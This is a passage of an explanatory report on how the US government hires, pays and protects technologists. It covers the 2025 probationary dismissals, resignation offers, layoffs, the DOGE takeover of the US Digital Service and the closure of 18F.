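# Political turnover and the 2025 federal workforce cuts as deterrents to recruiting technologists into the US government

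## How the US government hires, pays and protects technologists

In 2025 the US government dismissed many of its recent hires, paid other employees to resign, and closed or remade the teams that had brought software engineers and designers into public service. That December it announced a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year (people who work in software, data, AI, cybersecurity, product or design). Officials, researchers and former federal engineers disagree about whether technologists now consider government jobs too insecure to take, regardless of the pay or public purpose. The answer depends partly on how much job security technologists had before 2025, which ranged from considerable to very little.

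### Routes into a federal job

Federal law divides the executive branch's roughly two million civilian employees into three services. Most belong to the competitive service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment*. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, oversees the common standards under which applicants compete for these jobs. About a third of employees are in the excepted service, which covers posts that Congress, the president or OPM has exempted from competitive examination. The third service, the Senior Executive Service, consists of some 6,600 senior managers.

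A permanent job in the competitive service begins as a "career-conditional" appointment and becomes a "career" appointment after three years. Someone who has earned career status may leave government and later apply for vacancies that are not open to the general public.

A term appointment has a fixed end date and, in the competitive service, lasts more than one year and up to four. Agencies may use it for work they do not expect to need permanently, such as a project or a reorganisation. The excepted service also has term appointments. Where candidates are scarce, OPM can grant an agency direct-hire authority, which lets the agency fill permanent or term jobs without the usual ranking of applicants.

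The best-known digital teams relied heavily on fixed-term appointments. In May 2015 OPM allowed every agency to hire digital specialists into excepted posts for up to two years, as Federal News Network reported in *OPM grants all agencies excepted hiring authorities for digital services*. The US Digital Service (USDS), a White House unit, brought in engineers from industry for short stays to repair agencies' online services. Its *2016 Impact Report* counted more than 200 recruits on "term-limited tours of duty". In 2021 the USDS application page gave four years as the maximum stay and one or two as usual. A USDS recruiter told a Girl Geek X audience in 2024 that all the unit's roles were term-limited to keep new people coming in. USDS seems to have chosen this limit, because the law did not require it. The *Excepted Service Consolidated Listing of Schedules A, B, and C Exceptions*, current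 to June 2022, shows that the White House budget office, where USDS then sat, could also appoint digital experts permanently.

18F, a software consultancy inside the General Services Administration, had more ways to hire. The version of 18F's *Hiring Authorities* that the government archived on 20 January 2025 lists excepted-service terms of one to four years, direct-hire terms of up to eight years for IT specialists, and permanent posts, including some in information security.

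The US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced AI models from within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), hired for both permanent and fixed-term positions. NIST's *Management and Program Analyst (AI) Job in Washington, DC* (2024) offered a permanent position writing briefings and policy analysis. For technical staff, NIST's *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025) was labelled "Temporary" and said the appointment could be extended up to four years. NIST's *IT Specialist (AI) Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* (2024) included the same sentence about extension, but the copy on a commercial jobs site is labelled "Permanent", probably by mistake. If these adverts are typical, most of the people who tested the models were on fixed-term appointments.

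A person hired for a two-year term expects to serve the full term and may hope for an extension, but has no lifetime job security to lose. An engineer dismissed five months into such a term loses nineteen months of salary, which is a serious loss but much smaller than losing a career.

### Probation and dismissal as of January 2025

New permanent employees normally began with a probationary period, which lasted one year in the competitive service. In the excepted service it lasted one year for veterans with hiring preference (and certain relatives) and two years for everyone else, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on the Rights of Probationary Employees*, issued in February 2025 by AFGE, the largest federal union. Experience outside the federal government did not shorten the period, even for an engineer with twenty years in industry.

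An agency that wanted to dismiss a probationer for poor work or conduct had to provide only a written explanation and a date, as the Partnership for Public Service's *Your rights as a probationary employee* explains. The probationer could appeal on a few narrow grounds, chiefly that the agency had acted for partisan political reasons or because of the person's marital status. (OPM abolished the regulations behind those appeals in June 2025, and OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* describes the limited process that replaced them in September 2026.)

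Employees were much harder to dismiss after probation. The agency had to give at least 30 days' written notice with reasons and allow time for a reply. The employee could then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which Congress created in 1978 to separate judging personnel disputes from writing personnel rules. The agency generally had to prove to the board that the alleged conduct had happened, that it was related to the efficiency of the service, and that the penalty was reasonable. Even then, the agency could lose if it had made a harmful procedural error or broken the law. Holders of policy-making posts, mostly political appointees, had none of these rights. A new category called Schedule Policy/Career has since extended that exception to some career staff.

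Term employees could earn the same protection, but they often had to serve much of their term first. Those in the competitive service gained it after a year. A non-veteran in an excepted post generally needed two years of continuous service, so an engineer on a two-year digital-service appointment would have qualified, at the earliest, on the day the appointment ended.

### How a layoff traditionally chose who left

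Those rules concern dismissal for something the employee did. A federal layoff, or reduction in force, abolishes positions, and an agency may not use one to remove an individual for poor performance. The agency decides whether to conduct a layoff and which positions to cut, but the law sets the factors that determine who leaves: tenure, veterans' preference, length of service and performance. Congress named these factors in the Veterans' Preference Act of 1944, which the Federal Register's *Reduction in Force* (2026) quotes, and they still applied in January 2025.

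The Congressional Research Service's *Reductions in Force (RIFs)* (2025) describes the procedure for a reduction in force. The agency first defines a "competitive area", which may be the whole agency or one separately run office in one locality. Within that area, it groups jobs similar enough that employees could swap them, and ranks the employees in each group.

In a layoff, an agency ranks employees first by tenure. Career employees who have finished probation rank highest, followed by career-conditional employees and career employees on a new probation, then employees on term appointments. Within each of these groups, veterans with a service-connected disability of 30% or more rank highest, followed by other veterans with preference, then everyone else. The agency ranks employees who are still tied by length of federal service, including military service, and counts good performance ratings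 as extra years. It releases the lowest-ranked employees first.

Suppose an agency had three data scientists doing identical work: a career employee with twelve years' service and middling ratings, a career-conditional employee with two years' service and outstanding ratings, and a veteran on a three-year term. If the agency cut two of the posts, the veteran would go first and the career-conditional employee second, because performance counts only between employees who rank equally on tenure and veterans' preference. Most recently hired technologists therefore started near the bottom of the retention list, even if they performed well.

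Employees who lost their position could sometimes take a job held by someone ranked lower. They normally received 60 days' notice and could appeal to the MSPB if the agency had not followed the rules. But the ranking protected no one if an agency drew the competitive area around a single office and abolished every job in it.

### The pay ceiling and what was supposed to make up for it

Most federal salaries follow the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades (GS-1 to GS-15) with ten steps each. By law, these salaries cannot exceed the pay of a certain level of political appointee. Federal News Network's *After 2% federal pay raise for 2025, pay compression spreads* put that limit at $195,200 for 2025. In OPM's pay table for Washington that year, a GS-15 employee reached the limit at the sixth step, so the last four steps brought no further increase.

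NIST had its own pay system, but it made little difference to maximum pay. The institute's January 2025 advert listed a salary of $120,579 to $195,200, as did NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* notice for a research scientist that December. In the General Schedule pay table for Washington, $120,579 is the bottom step of GS-13 and $195,200 is the pay ceiling. For 2026, USDS's *Apply now* page lists a maximum of $197,200.

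The best general comparison with private employers is the Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024). It matched federal workers with private-sector workers who had similar education and other characteristics. Federal Times' *Federal workers with only high school degrees outearn private sector* (2024) summarised the results. Federal workers with no more than a high school education earned 17% more per hour than their private counterparts. Those with a bachelor's degree earned 10% less but had benefits worth 44% more. Those with a doctorate or professional degree earned 29% less and had benefits worth about the same.

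If those gaps held at the ceiling, a person earning $195,200 in government would earn about $217,000 outside it with a bachelor's degree, or $275,000 with a doctorate. These figures are only illustrative, because the averages cover every occupation, including lawyers and doctors. They are probably too low for senior technologists, because technology companies often pay partly in shares that vest over several years, as the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* points out, and a federal salary has no equivalent.

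Job security, a pension and a public mission were supposed to cover some of the difference. But under the Federal Employees Retirement System, the basic pension vests only after five years of civilian service, so a technologist who left after two years, or after the full four, with no other federal service did not qualify for it. (The government also matches contributions to a separate retirement savings plan, up to 5% of pay.) The 44% advantage in benefits therefore overstates what a typical digital-service recruit would have gained.

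Recruiters therefore relied mainly on the mission to attract candidates. USDS's *Hiring Top Technical Talent from the Private Sector* describes building a network of influential people who could vouch for the importance and "professional respectability" of public service. The unit also shortened its hiring process and had engineers assess engineering candidates. By September 2016 it had hired 196 experts, well ahead of schedule, even though the jobs offered almost no long-term security.

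Job security did matter to some technologists, since many worked in ordinary agencies, outside the celebrated teams. In the 2025 essay *Government can't attract tech talent while Trump is pushing them out*, a data scientist who had worked for the Army and then for the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps wrote that "mission and stability were selling points" when recruiting was already difficult. That is one recruiter's experience, but it fits the structure of the jobs, because security and the pension made up more of a job's appeal the longer someone planned to stay.

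### Four things "instability" can mean

A candidate who turns down a federal job as too unstable may have any of four concerns. These often occur together but call for different remedies. For example, a longer contract might reassure someone who fears dismissal but not someone who dislikes what the job has become.

The most obvious worry is losing the job. Dismissal and layoff rates measure that risk, and probation rules, appeal rights and retention rankings directly affect it. The loss depends on the type of appointment. A career employee with four years of service would lose a pension that is about to vest, while someone on a two-year term would lose the months remaining in it.

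A job can also survive but change purpose. In January 2025 the institute advertised for people to evaluate AI systems in compliance with Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Applications were open from 16 to 22 January, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January. The December notice, for a post at the same salary, described the work as furthering the new administration's AI Action Plan. Much of the technical work was similar, and some candidates would prefer the later version. But an employee who took the job because of its earlier purpose could not appeal to the MSPB over a change of policy.

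Political conflict with the employer can arise even when the job and its purpose are safe. An engineer may object to what an administration does elsewhere, or expect its leaders to treat career staff as opponents. In the essay, the Homeland Security data scientist describes quitting after an abrupt order to work full-time from an office 75 minutes away, and complains of an "atmosphere of contempt" towards federal workers. This worry depends more than the others on the candidate's own politics, so it can change who applies without changing how many, because an administration that repels its critics may attract its supporters.

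Finally, a candidate may doubt that the unit will survive. Many people joined for a particular team's colleagues and access, rather than to work for the government in general. USDS's *Hiring FAQ* still presents the unit as unlike the rest of government, and attributes part of its impact to its place in the Executive Office of the President. If such a team closes, its permanent members may move to a vacant post elsewhere with the same grade, pay and legal rights, but still lose the colleagues and access they joined for. Members on fixed terms also lose the prospect of an extension.

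## The firings, resignation offers and layoffs of 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump froze most federal hiring and told the White House budget office to work with OPM on a plan to shrink the workforce. The freeze exempted some jobs, including those in immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the freeze still applied in June 2026, with no end date. During 2025 the administration also paid employees to resign, dismissed many who were on probation, and laid off others by abolishing their posts. Most of the technologists who left that year resigned or retired, but the dismissals probably did more to change what new recruits could expect.

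### The resignation offer and the February dismissals

On 28 January OPM emailed federal employees an offer known as the "Fork in the Road". Anyone who agreed to resign by 30 September could stop work and receive full pay and benefits until then. Employees about to retire could stay on the payroll until the end of December. OPM wrote that it could not give those who stayed "full assurance regarding the certainty of your position", as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year*. The advocacy page *DOGE's war on the federal workforce by the numbers* (2025) points out that OPM also expected most agencies to shrink.

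An engineer could accept the resignation offer at once and collect up to eight months' salary while looking for other work, or keep a job that the government had just described as uncertain. In July 2026, a federal appeals judge hearing a lawsuit over the offer asked what would happen if the programme were cancelled more than a year after people had accepted it, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Wary Of Reinstating 'Fork In The Road' Suit*.

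OPM had meanwhile prepared to remove employees on probation. On 20 January it told agencies to list them all within four days and decide promptly whom to keep. On 12 February it told agencies to complete the dismissals by the end of the next day, then extended the deadline to 17 February. Agencies could keep only their best performers in "mission-critical" roles, unless OPM approved an exemption. OPM's emails appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). In less than a month, agencies dismissed 25,406 people.

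OPM gave agencies a template letter that cited poor performance as the reason for every recipient, and it told agencies that they did not need an earlier appraisal to support this. In practice, whether people kept their jobs depended more on the position than on the person in it. The National Transportation Safety Board had 20 probationary employees and decided to keep them all. Its chair had to write to OPM a second time, explaining that 19 of them were working on two recent air crashes and a bridge collapse, before an OPM adviser agreed that they could stay.

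On 13 February the Energy Department fired 350 people from the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, then reversed the decision within a day, according to Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* (2025).

The White House justified the cuts by saying there were "too many federal employees". OPM's acting director said Americans deserved a government that was "lean, efficient and focused on core priorities", according to Federal News Network's *How the Trump administration's workforce cuts stack up against federal employment history* (2025). Starting with probationers was also convenient. According to Gupta Wessler's *Brief of Petitioners* (2026), filed for some of those dismissed, OPM had advised agencies that they could dismiss probationers without triggering appeals to the MSPB. A formal layoff would have required advance notice and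 a ranking of employees.

### Why the dismissals fell on new technologists

In mid-February 2025, almost everyone who had joined the competitive service in the previous year was on probation, as were most non-veterans who had joined the excepted service since February 2023. Some experienced employees who had recently changed jobs or become managers were also on probation. New engineers were therefore exposed to this round of cuts while most long-serving staff were safe, regardless of performance.

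The federal workforce became more experienced as a result. The share of employees with less than two years' service fell from 16.2% to 10.3% during 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The hiring freeze contributed to the fall because few new employees replaced those who passed the two-year mark. Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, told reporters that the share of employees under 30 had dropped from 8.9% to 7.9%, and that a disproportionate number of those who left were "young, tech-savvy" staff.

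The timing was especially bad for AI specialists. President Biden had begun a recruitment drive, the AI Talent Surge, and by October 2024 the White House reported that agencies had hired 250 AI practitioners, according to Lawfare. The task force running the drive planned to hire more than 500 AI and technology experts between September 2024 and September 2025. Non-veterans who joined through the drive in excepted posts would still have been on probation in February 2025, as would competitive-service recruits who joined after mid-February 2024.

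There is no official count of how many of these recruits the government dismissed. The closest figure is an estimate by Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year. In April 2025 she estimated that about 10% of them still worked for the federal government (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). That would mean about 225 had left, but this number includes people who resigned, as Quirarte did 23 days into the new administration.

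Several former officials told Bennett that the administration had pushed out most of the group. Some lost their jobs as probationary employees and others as term employees. More lost theirs when DOGE took over the US Digital Service and when 18F closed. The evidence probably doesn't support a more precise estimate than "most". That estimate comes from people who had built the programme and were angry at its loss, although the probation rules make it easy to believe.

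### A right upheld and a job not returned

Unions and non-profit groups sued OPM on 19 February 2025 in *AFGE v. OPM*. On 13 March Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ordered the departments of Agriculture, Defense, Energy, Interior, Treasury and Veterans Affairs to offer dismissed probationary employees their jobs back. He called the claim that they had performed poorly "a sham" meant to avoid legal requirements, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Thousands of fired federal workers must be offered reinstatement, a judge rules* (2025). He also said several times that an administration could shrink the workforce if it followed the law. The White House replied that a single judge was trying to seize the president's power to hire and fire.

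The order covered about 16,000 people. A court in Maryland issued a similar order in a case brought by states, and together the two orders applied to about 20 agencies. The Supreme Court suspended Alsup's order, and a federal appeals court suspended the Maryland one and later found that the states had no standing to sue.

In his main ruling, on 12 September 2025, Alsup held that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to dismiss staff and that its directive was unlawful. The government had argued that OPM only gave guidance and each agency made its own decisions. The emails about exemptions seriously weakened that defence because they showed agencies asking OPM for permission to keep people.

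Even so, Alsup did not order reinstatement. He wrote that the Supreme Court had made clear it would overrule such an order, that many of the dismissed workers had found other jobs, and that many "would have no post to return to" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules*, 2025). He told agencies to correct the workers' files and to write to them, in most cases by 14 November, that they had not been dismissed for performance or conduct. He also barred a repeat of the directive (Bogardus, *Judge rules Trump's firing of probationary staffers illegal*, 2025).

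The government appealed, and in August 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to reverse the ruling. It argued that OPM had acted within its powers, that the district court had no jurisdiction, and that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*. The appeal appears to be pending.

Another group of probationers, from the departments of Homeland Security and the Interior, appealed to the MSPB. They argued that their dismissals were really layoffs, which even probationers may appeal. The Interior Department had reviewed 4,101 positions held by probationers and marked 1,712 for elimination, without assessing anyone's performance. An administrative judge at the board accepted that performance had played no part, but held that the board had no jurisdiction because the agencies had considered the employees' probationary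 status first and their positions only afterwards. The workers' lawyers call this reasoning circular because it relies partly on the agencies' failure to follow the layoff rules. In July 2026 they asked the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the board's decisions, to overturn the ruling. If the judge's view prevails, an agency could dismiss large numbers of new staff without having to defend its choices before the board.

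Many of the dismissed probationers got their jobs back, at least for a time. GAO counted only 6,697 departures in 2025 that the large agencies recorded as dismissals during probation, about a quarter of the number dismissed in February and March. Presumably, most of the others returned because of the court orders or because their agency reversed its decision, and some then left in another way. Using news reports and agency announcements, Brookings counted 25,747 cases in 2025 in which the government fired people and then took them back, including some who had never been on probation. Courts had ordered about half of these returns. In about a quarter, the agency acted before or without a court ruling.

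A prospective applicant could reasonably infer that a new federal employee has some legal rights but cannot count on them to save the job. The September ruling came seven months after the dismissals, which is more than a quarter of a two-year term. It gave the workers a clean record, which helps when applying elsewhere, but the law under which the unions sued does not allow courts to award damages. The workers who did return did so because of temporary orders or because their agency needed them. That might reassure an engineer with a skill the agency badly needed, but it would not reassure someone in a job that officials considered optional.

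### The layoffs of the summer and autumn

On 11 February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to prepare "large-scale reductions in force", aimed at work that no statute required. The Department of Health and Human Services removed several senior IT and cybersecurity officials when it restructured in April. A federal court then halted large layoffs at about 20 agencies, but the Supreme Court lifted the ban. The State Department began sending 1,800 layoff notices on 11 July. The lawsuit that led to the ban was still under way in June 2026.

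The next round came during the government shutdown of October and November 2025, when Congress had not approved funding for most agencies. The White House budget office told agencies to use the shutdown to lay people off, and they issued more than 4,000 notices. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention withdrew about 700 that had gone by mistake to people on response teams for diseases such as Ebola. On 15 October Judge Susan Illston, also in San Francisco, halted the layoffs. The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November cancelled the notices and generally barred further layoffs until 30 January 2026.

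In September 2026 the government settled the remaining lawsuit and agreed to tell agencies that it had abandoned the shutdown policy, according to *Unions Win Withdrawal of Shutdown Mass Firing Orders* (2026), a statement from SEIU, one of the largest US unions. The settlement restored the positions of about 4,200 people, gave back pay to anyone who had not received it, and required 30 days' public notice of future layoffs. But it may protect these workers only until the end of 2026, according to *Federal worker unions get shutdown settlement win over Trump* (2026), an article in the left-wing newspaper People's World.

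The shutdown layoffs were easier to undo than the February dismissals, partly because the usual 60 days' notice gave a judge and then Congress time to intervene. OPM had advised agencies to remove probationary employees immediately, or after at most four weeks' paid leave. Notice does not always save a job, as the State Department's layoffs show. Still, a recruit who completes probation gains a notice period during which a judge or Congress may block a layoff, and in 2025 that extra time proved more useful than winning in court afterwards.

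### How many technologists left, and how

Between 20 January and 31 December 2025, 19,519 people left federal jobs in IT management, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications, out of 352,285 departures across the government. Nextgov/FCW took these figures from OPM data and put the net loss of technology staff at 17,228. The technology figures leave out designers and many product managers, so they undercount technologists in the broad sense.

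The difference between departures and the net loss implies that agencies hired 2,291 people into these occupations, or one for every 8.5 who left. GAO's figures, which include temporary staff, show that the large agencies as a whole hired one person for every three who left. In November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the administration had beaten its target of four departures for each new hire, and the ratio for technologists was more than twice that target. This ratio is weak evidence of how many people wanted the jobs, because the freeze kept most vacancies closed and many of the exemptions went to other kinds of work. Homeland Security alone hired 25,728 people during the year.

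It is harder to tell whether technologists left at a higher rate than other employees, because the published accounts of the losses do not include the number of technologists employed at the start. Technologists made up 5.5% of those who left, so their rate was higher only if they made up less than 5.5% of the workforce. The major agencies had about 2.28 million employees in December 2024, so the threshold is about 126,000 technologists. (Adding the smaller agencies would raise it slightly.) If the listed occupations had employed 110,000 people, 17.7% of them would have left, compared with about 15.4% of all employees. If they had employed 140,000, 13.9% would have left.

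How they left is clearer. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, used a narrower list of 17,074 departures, covering only IT management and telecommunications. The table compares these with departures among all types of staff at 22 large agencies.

| How they left in 2025 | All staff at 22 agencies (GAO) | IT and telecommunications staff (MeriTalk) |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred resignation | 128,589 (34.0%) | 8,910 (52.2%) |
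| Formal layoff | 6,331 (1.7%) | 435 (2.5%) |
| Dismissal during probation | 6,697 (1.8%) | Not listed separately |
| Everything else | 236,105 (62.5%) | 7,729 (45.3%) |
| Total | 377,722 | 17,074 |

Formal layoffs removed very few technologists. Deferred resignation accounted for over half of the departures in IT and telecommunications, compared with about a third among all staff. This may be because technologists expected to find other work easily and so had more to gain from months of paid leave. The data cannot confirm this because they do not include where people went. Another possibility is that IT staff included more people close to retirement.

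The last category for IT and telecommunications staff combines ordinary resignations and retirements with dismissals of probationary employees and expired terms. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE*, OPM also moved terminations for conduct and performance into a group called "other separations", which includes deaths, making dismissals harder to isolate. The number of technologists dismissed in 2025 is therefore uncertain, although the number laid off is known almost exactly.

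Kupor has said that 92% of departures in 2025 were voluntary, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*. In December he estimated that 317,000 people would leave that year, about 24,000 of them involuntarily. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce's Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) reported that he counted 17,000 layoffs among the 24,000, far more than the 6,331 that GAO found. GAO had no data from the US Agency for International Development, which lost nearly all its staff, but that agency shrank by only about 4,600 people, which could explain less than half of the difference.

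Critics object to calling these departures "voluntary". Many former employees told Nextgov/FCW that they had left because of a hostile workplace or because managers had threatened them with a layoff if they refused the offer. A former Social Security employee quoted by Brookings thought it "better just to take it voluntarily than being forced out". The critics have a good case about deferred resignation, since OPM combined the payment with a warning about what might happen to those who stayed. But the offer was also generous, and some people who accepted it would have retired or changed jobs anyway.

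Pew's totals, repeated in *New hiring initiatives target early career talent*, show 348,219 departures in 2025, about 156,000 (80.8%) more than in 2024. By September 2026 OPM had recorded 141,084 deferred resignations (*Workforce Changes*, 2026). That is close enough to the increase to suggest that far more of the extra departures came from the resignation offer than from dismissals or layoffs. The figures cannot show how many people would have accepted the offer if they had felt safe in their jobs.

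### The tax agency and the cybersecurity agency

The Treasury, most of whose staff work for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), shrank by 26% between December 2024 and January 2026. It lost 1,462 IT and telecommunications staff through deferred resignation, second only to the Defense Department, which lost 3,357. Defense had more than six times as many employees in total, so the Treasury's loss was much larger relative to its size.

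The IRS soon found that it lacked skills in tax processing, IT and customer service. It announced plans to bring back 700 people who had accepted deferred resignation, though these were revenue agents and revenue officers, who examine and collect taxes. Nextgov/FCW reported that the loss of technology staff also slowed the modernisation of the agency's main tax systems. Because employees decided whether to take the offer, the IRS lost people it would have preferred to keep.

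In February 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend government networks and critical services from attack, cut more than 130 positions held by probationary employees, according to Axios' *The long-lasting impact of cyber job cuts*. Its parent department, Homeland Security, later put the department-wide total of such cuts at about 313. If that total includes the agency's cuts, about two-fifths of the cuts in a department of 231,000 people fell on one small, highly technical agency. The department shrank by less than 1% over the year.

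At an Axios event that month, Chrissy Houlahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said of the next generation of recruits that the cuts had "discouraged them completely" from government work. Chris Krebs, who ran the agency during Trump's first term, was also worried by the cuts, but when he tried to hire some of its existing staff into private companies, they told him they preferred the mission to the money. Both could be right, because people already committed to a job may put up with risks that would stop an outsider from applying.

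### Whether the cuts went too far

Officials have defended both the aim and the results. Kupor said in late 2025 that the goal was to cut the cost of delivering services, and that the number of employees mattered less. Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, conceded in January 2026 that there had been "quite a bit of disruption", but said that disruption was not bad in itself and that the government had seen no major system failures.

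Barbaccia's point is fair but incomplete, because a shortage of technologists may first cause delays. Nextgov/FCW reported that staff losses had stalled the overhaul of a system for tracking diseases such as tuberculosis and had put the health insurance programme for postal workers at risk of operational failure. Kupor replied that the government had lacked technical skills for years before Trump returned to office. He is right, but that long-standing shortage is also a reason to be careful about which technologists leave.

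When Nextgov/FCW asked Kupor whether layoffs had ever gone too far, he said this was "not a surprising outcome, unfortunately" for anyone who had been through such cuts. He added that people do the best they can with the information they have at the time. He did not name any layoff he regretted, but he seemed to admit that some had been mistakes.

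## The US Digital Service becomes the US DOGE Service, and 18F closes

The US Digital Service (USDS) and 18F were small, but engineers in private industry knew them better than almost any other government team. Both had recruited mainly by offering work of public value. In early 2025 the administration took over USDS for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk publicly led at first, and abolished 18F. Dozens of people at each team lost their jobs. Another 21 USDS employees resigned, and the reasons they published had little to do with job security.

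### How the Digital Service recruited

The Obama administration created USDS in August 2014, after HealthCare.gov, its website for buying health insurance, broke down at launch. Mikey Dickerson left Google to run the new unit and recruited mid-career and senior technologists, according to Scripps News' *Inside DOGE’s ‘hostile takeover’ of the US Digital Service* (2025). Most took large pay cuts, and one former employee said that technologists eventually "get tired of getting rich" and want to work on real problems.

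Some recruits came through personal contacts. *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency* (Goldman, 2025) describes a founding member who joined in December 2014 because colleagues at her health technology company were starting the unit and wanted someone who understood medical data. Staff worked in small teams inside agencies and let the agencies take the credit. "We are not building careers in federal government," one of them told Goldman. They designed the first version of Direct File, the tax agency's free filing service, and a tool for tracking passport renewals.

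Slodysko and Tau (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse*, that the unit's influence came from acting on behalf of the White House. Some agencies' technology chiefs resented the newcomers but had to deal with them. That access was just as useful to DOGE. A former employee told Scripps News that Musk's team had no interest in USDS itself and "just wanted the container".

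### The takeover

On 20 January 2025 President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, keeping its initials. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) explains that his order also moved it out of the White House budget office and made it a standalone unit within the Executive Office of the President. Within the service he created a temporary organisation to pursue DOGE's aims until 4 July 2026, while the service itself had no end date. The existing technologists and Musk's new arrivals now shared the US DOGE Service name, but the two groups rarely worked together.

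The order gave the service the job of modernising government software, and several of its former leaders liked the plan. Dickerson said it resembled the "wish list" he had drawn up when setting up the unit, according to Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Service employees are being re-interviewed under DOGE transition* (2025). Mina Hsiang, the most recent administrator, saw a real opportunity but warned that the service must not become a partisan tool. Some staff were also cautiously optimistic, and one told Scripps News that "the new folks look like us". A new name and a Republican president alone therefore did not deter these people. USDS had already worked through Trump's first term, when it and the administration found projects in common.

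On 21 January DOGE representatives interviewed the existing staff for 15 minutes each, which had not happened in the 2017 or 2021 presidential transitions. Employees told Scripps News that most of the interviewers were men in their twenties who would not give their surnames. The interviewers asked what made each person exceptional and which colleagues were not worth keeping. When one employee asked whether her interviewer had a security clearance, he replied that the interview was one-way. Others took technical assessments or were asked whether they would move to Washington. Several employees believed they had been given a loyalty test.

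The staff had few legal protections because they held fixed-term posts in the excepted service. According to Goldman, they heard at a meeting the following week that "the agency you joined no longer exists". When one of them asked about future recruitment, a DOGE human resources representative encouraged people to take the government's deferred resignation offer.

On 14 February an anonymous DOGE email account sent dismissal notices to about 40 people. Nextgov/FCW's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025) gives a range of 30 to 50. Most of those dismissed were designers, product managers, or human resources and contracting staff. Slodysko and Tau found only one engineer among them, Jonathan Kamens, who believed he lost his job for endorsing Kamala Harris on his blog and criticising Musk in chats with colleagues.

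So the risk of dismissal varied greatly between technologists in the same office. Designers had good reason to fear for their jobs, but engineers who kept their opinions to themselves had much less, because Musk was trying to retain them.

### Why 21 people resigned

On 25 February, 21 engineers, data scientists and product managers resigned together, about a third of the roughly 65 people left from the original team. All had held senior roles at technology companies such as Google and Amazon. They explained their decision in an unsigned letter to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

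Their main objection was to the purpose of the work. They wrote that they had sworn to serve the public under any president and could no longer keep that commitment. They refused to help "dismantle critical public services" or to lend their expertise to "carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions". They also quoted the aim of Trump's order, modernising federal technology, which by their account they could have accepted, and argued that DOGE was doing the opposite.

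The group accused DOGE of mishandling sensitive data and breaking critical systems, and said they would not use their skills to endanger either. They connected these concerns to the January interviews, in which people who would not identify themselves questioned government employees about their work.

They also wrote that the interviewers had asked about political loyalty and tried to set colleagues against each other. CBS News' *21 DOGE staffers, whose employment predated Musk agency, resign* quotes them as calling the process "designed to intimidate government employees".

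That phrase is the closest the group came, in the published passages, to expressing fear for their own jobs. They protested at the February dismissals because of the harm to the public, since the people dismissed had been modernising Social Security, veterans' services, disaster relief and student aid. They did not complain in those passages about their own pay, contracts or rights of appeal.

The public protest letter alone is weak evidence of motive, because its writers had good reason to leave out private worries. But those who commented elsewhere under their own names gave similar reasons. Anne Marshall, the unit's director of data science and engineering and a former Amazon engineer, wrote that she did not believe DOGE could continue the work of USDS. Itir Cole, who had led work on disease-tracking software, told Scripps News that DOGE had turned nonpartisan experts into "a political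 vehicle" and that this "changed the job".

The fairly low financial cost of resigning also mattered. Cole and another of the 21, the software engineer Naveen Eluthesen, had each served about a year and a half. If they were on the usual two-year tour, they gave up around six months' federal salary and could return to an industry that paid better.

Dismissals can also push out people who keep their own jobs. Cole wrote that nearly all of her team had lost their jobs, with no time to hand over their work. Another employee, on the staff since 2020, was working alone on a project after his team had gone, and told Goldman that he would resign once he finished it.

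White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said that protests and lawsuits would not deter Trump from making government more efficient and accountable. Katie Miller, a DOGE official, dismissed the group as remote workers who "hung Trans flags from their workplaces". Musk defended the wider effort at a cabinet meeting that week, saying that interest on the national debt now exceeded Defense Department spending and that the country would go bankrupt if this continued.

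The most important reply for potential applicants came from Harrison Fields, the White House principal deputy press secretary. He told Nextgov/FCW that "leftover career bureaucrats" who did not align with the president or DOGE were not welcome. His statement came close to confirming the allegation by the 21 that political loyalty was becoming a condition of employment.

### 18F closes overnight

A group of White House innovation fellows launched 18F in March 2014 within the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for other agencies. 18F charged those agencies fees to build software or help them buy it. By its tenth anniversary, it had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies and several other public bodies.

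Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) recounts that inspectors found in the early years that 18F had broken federal rules and cost more than it earned. In 2023, they found that it had misled agencies about the security of Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. In its last few years, 18F won back some of its customers' trust, partly by helping the tax agency build Direct File.

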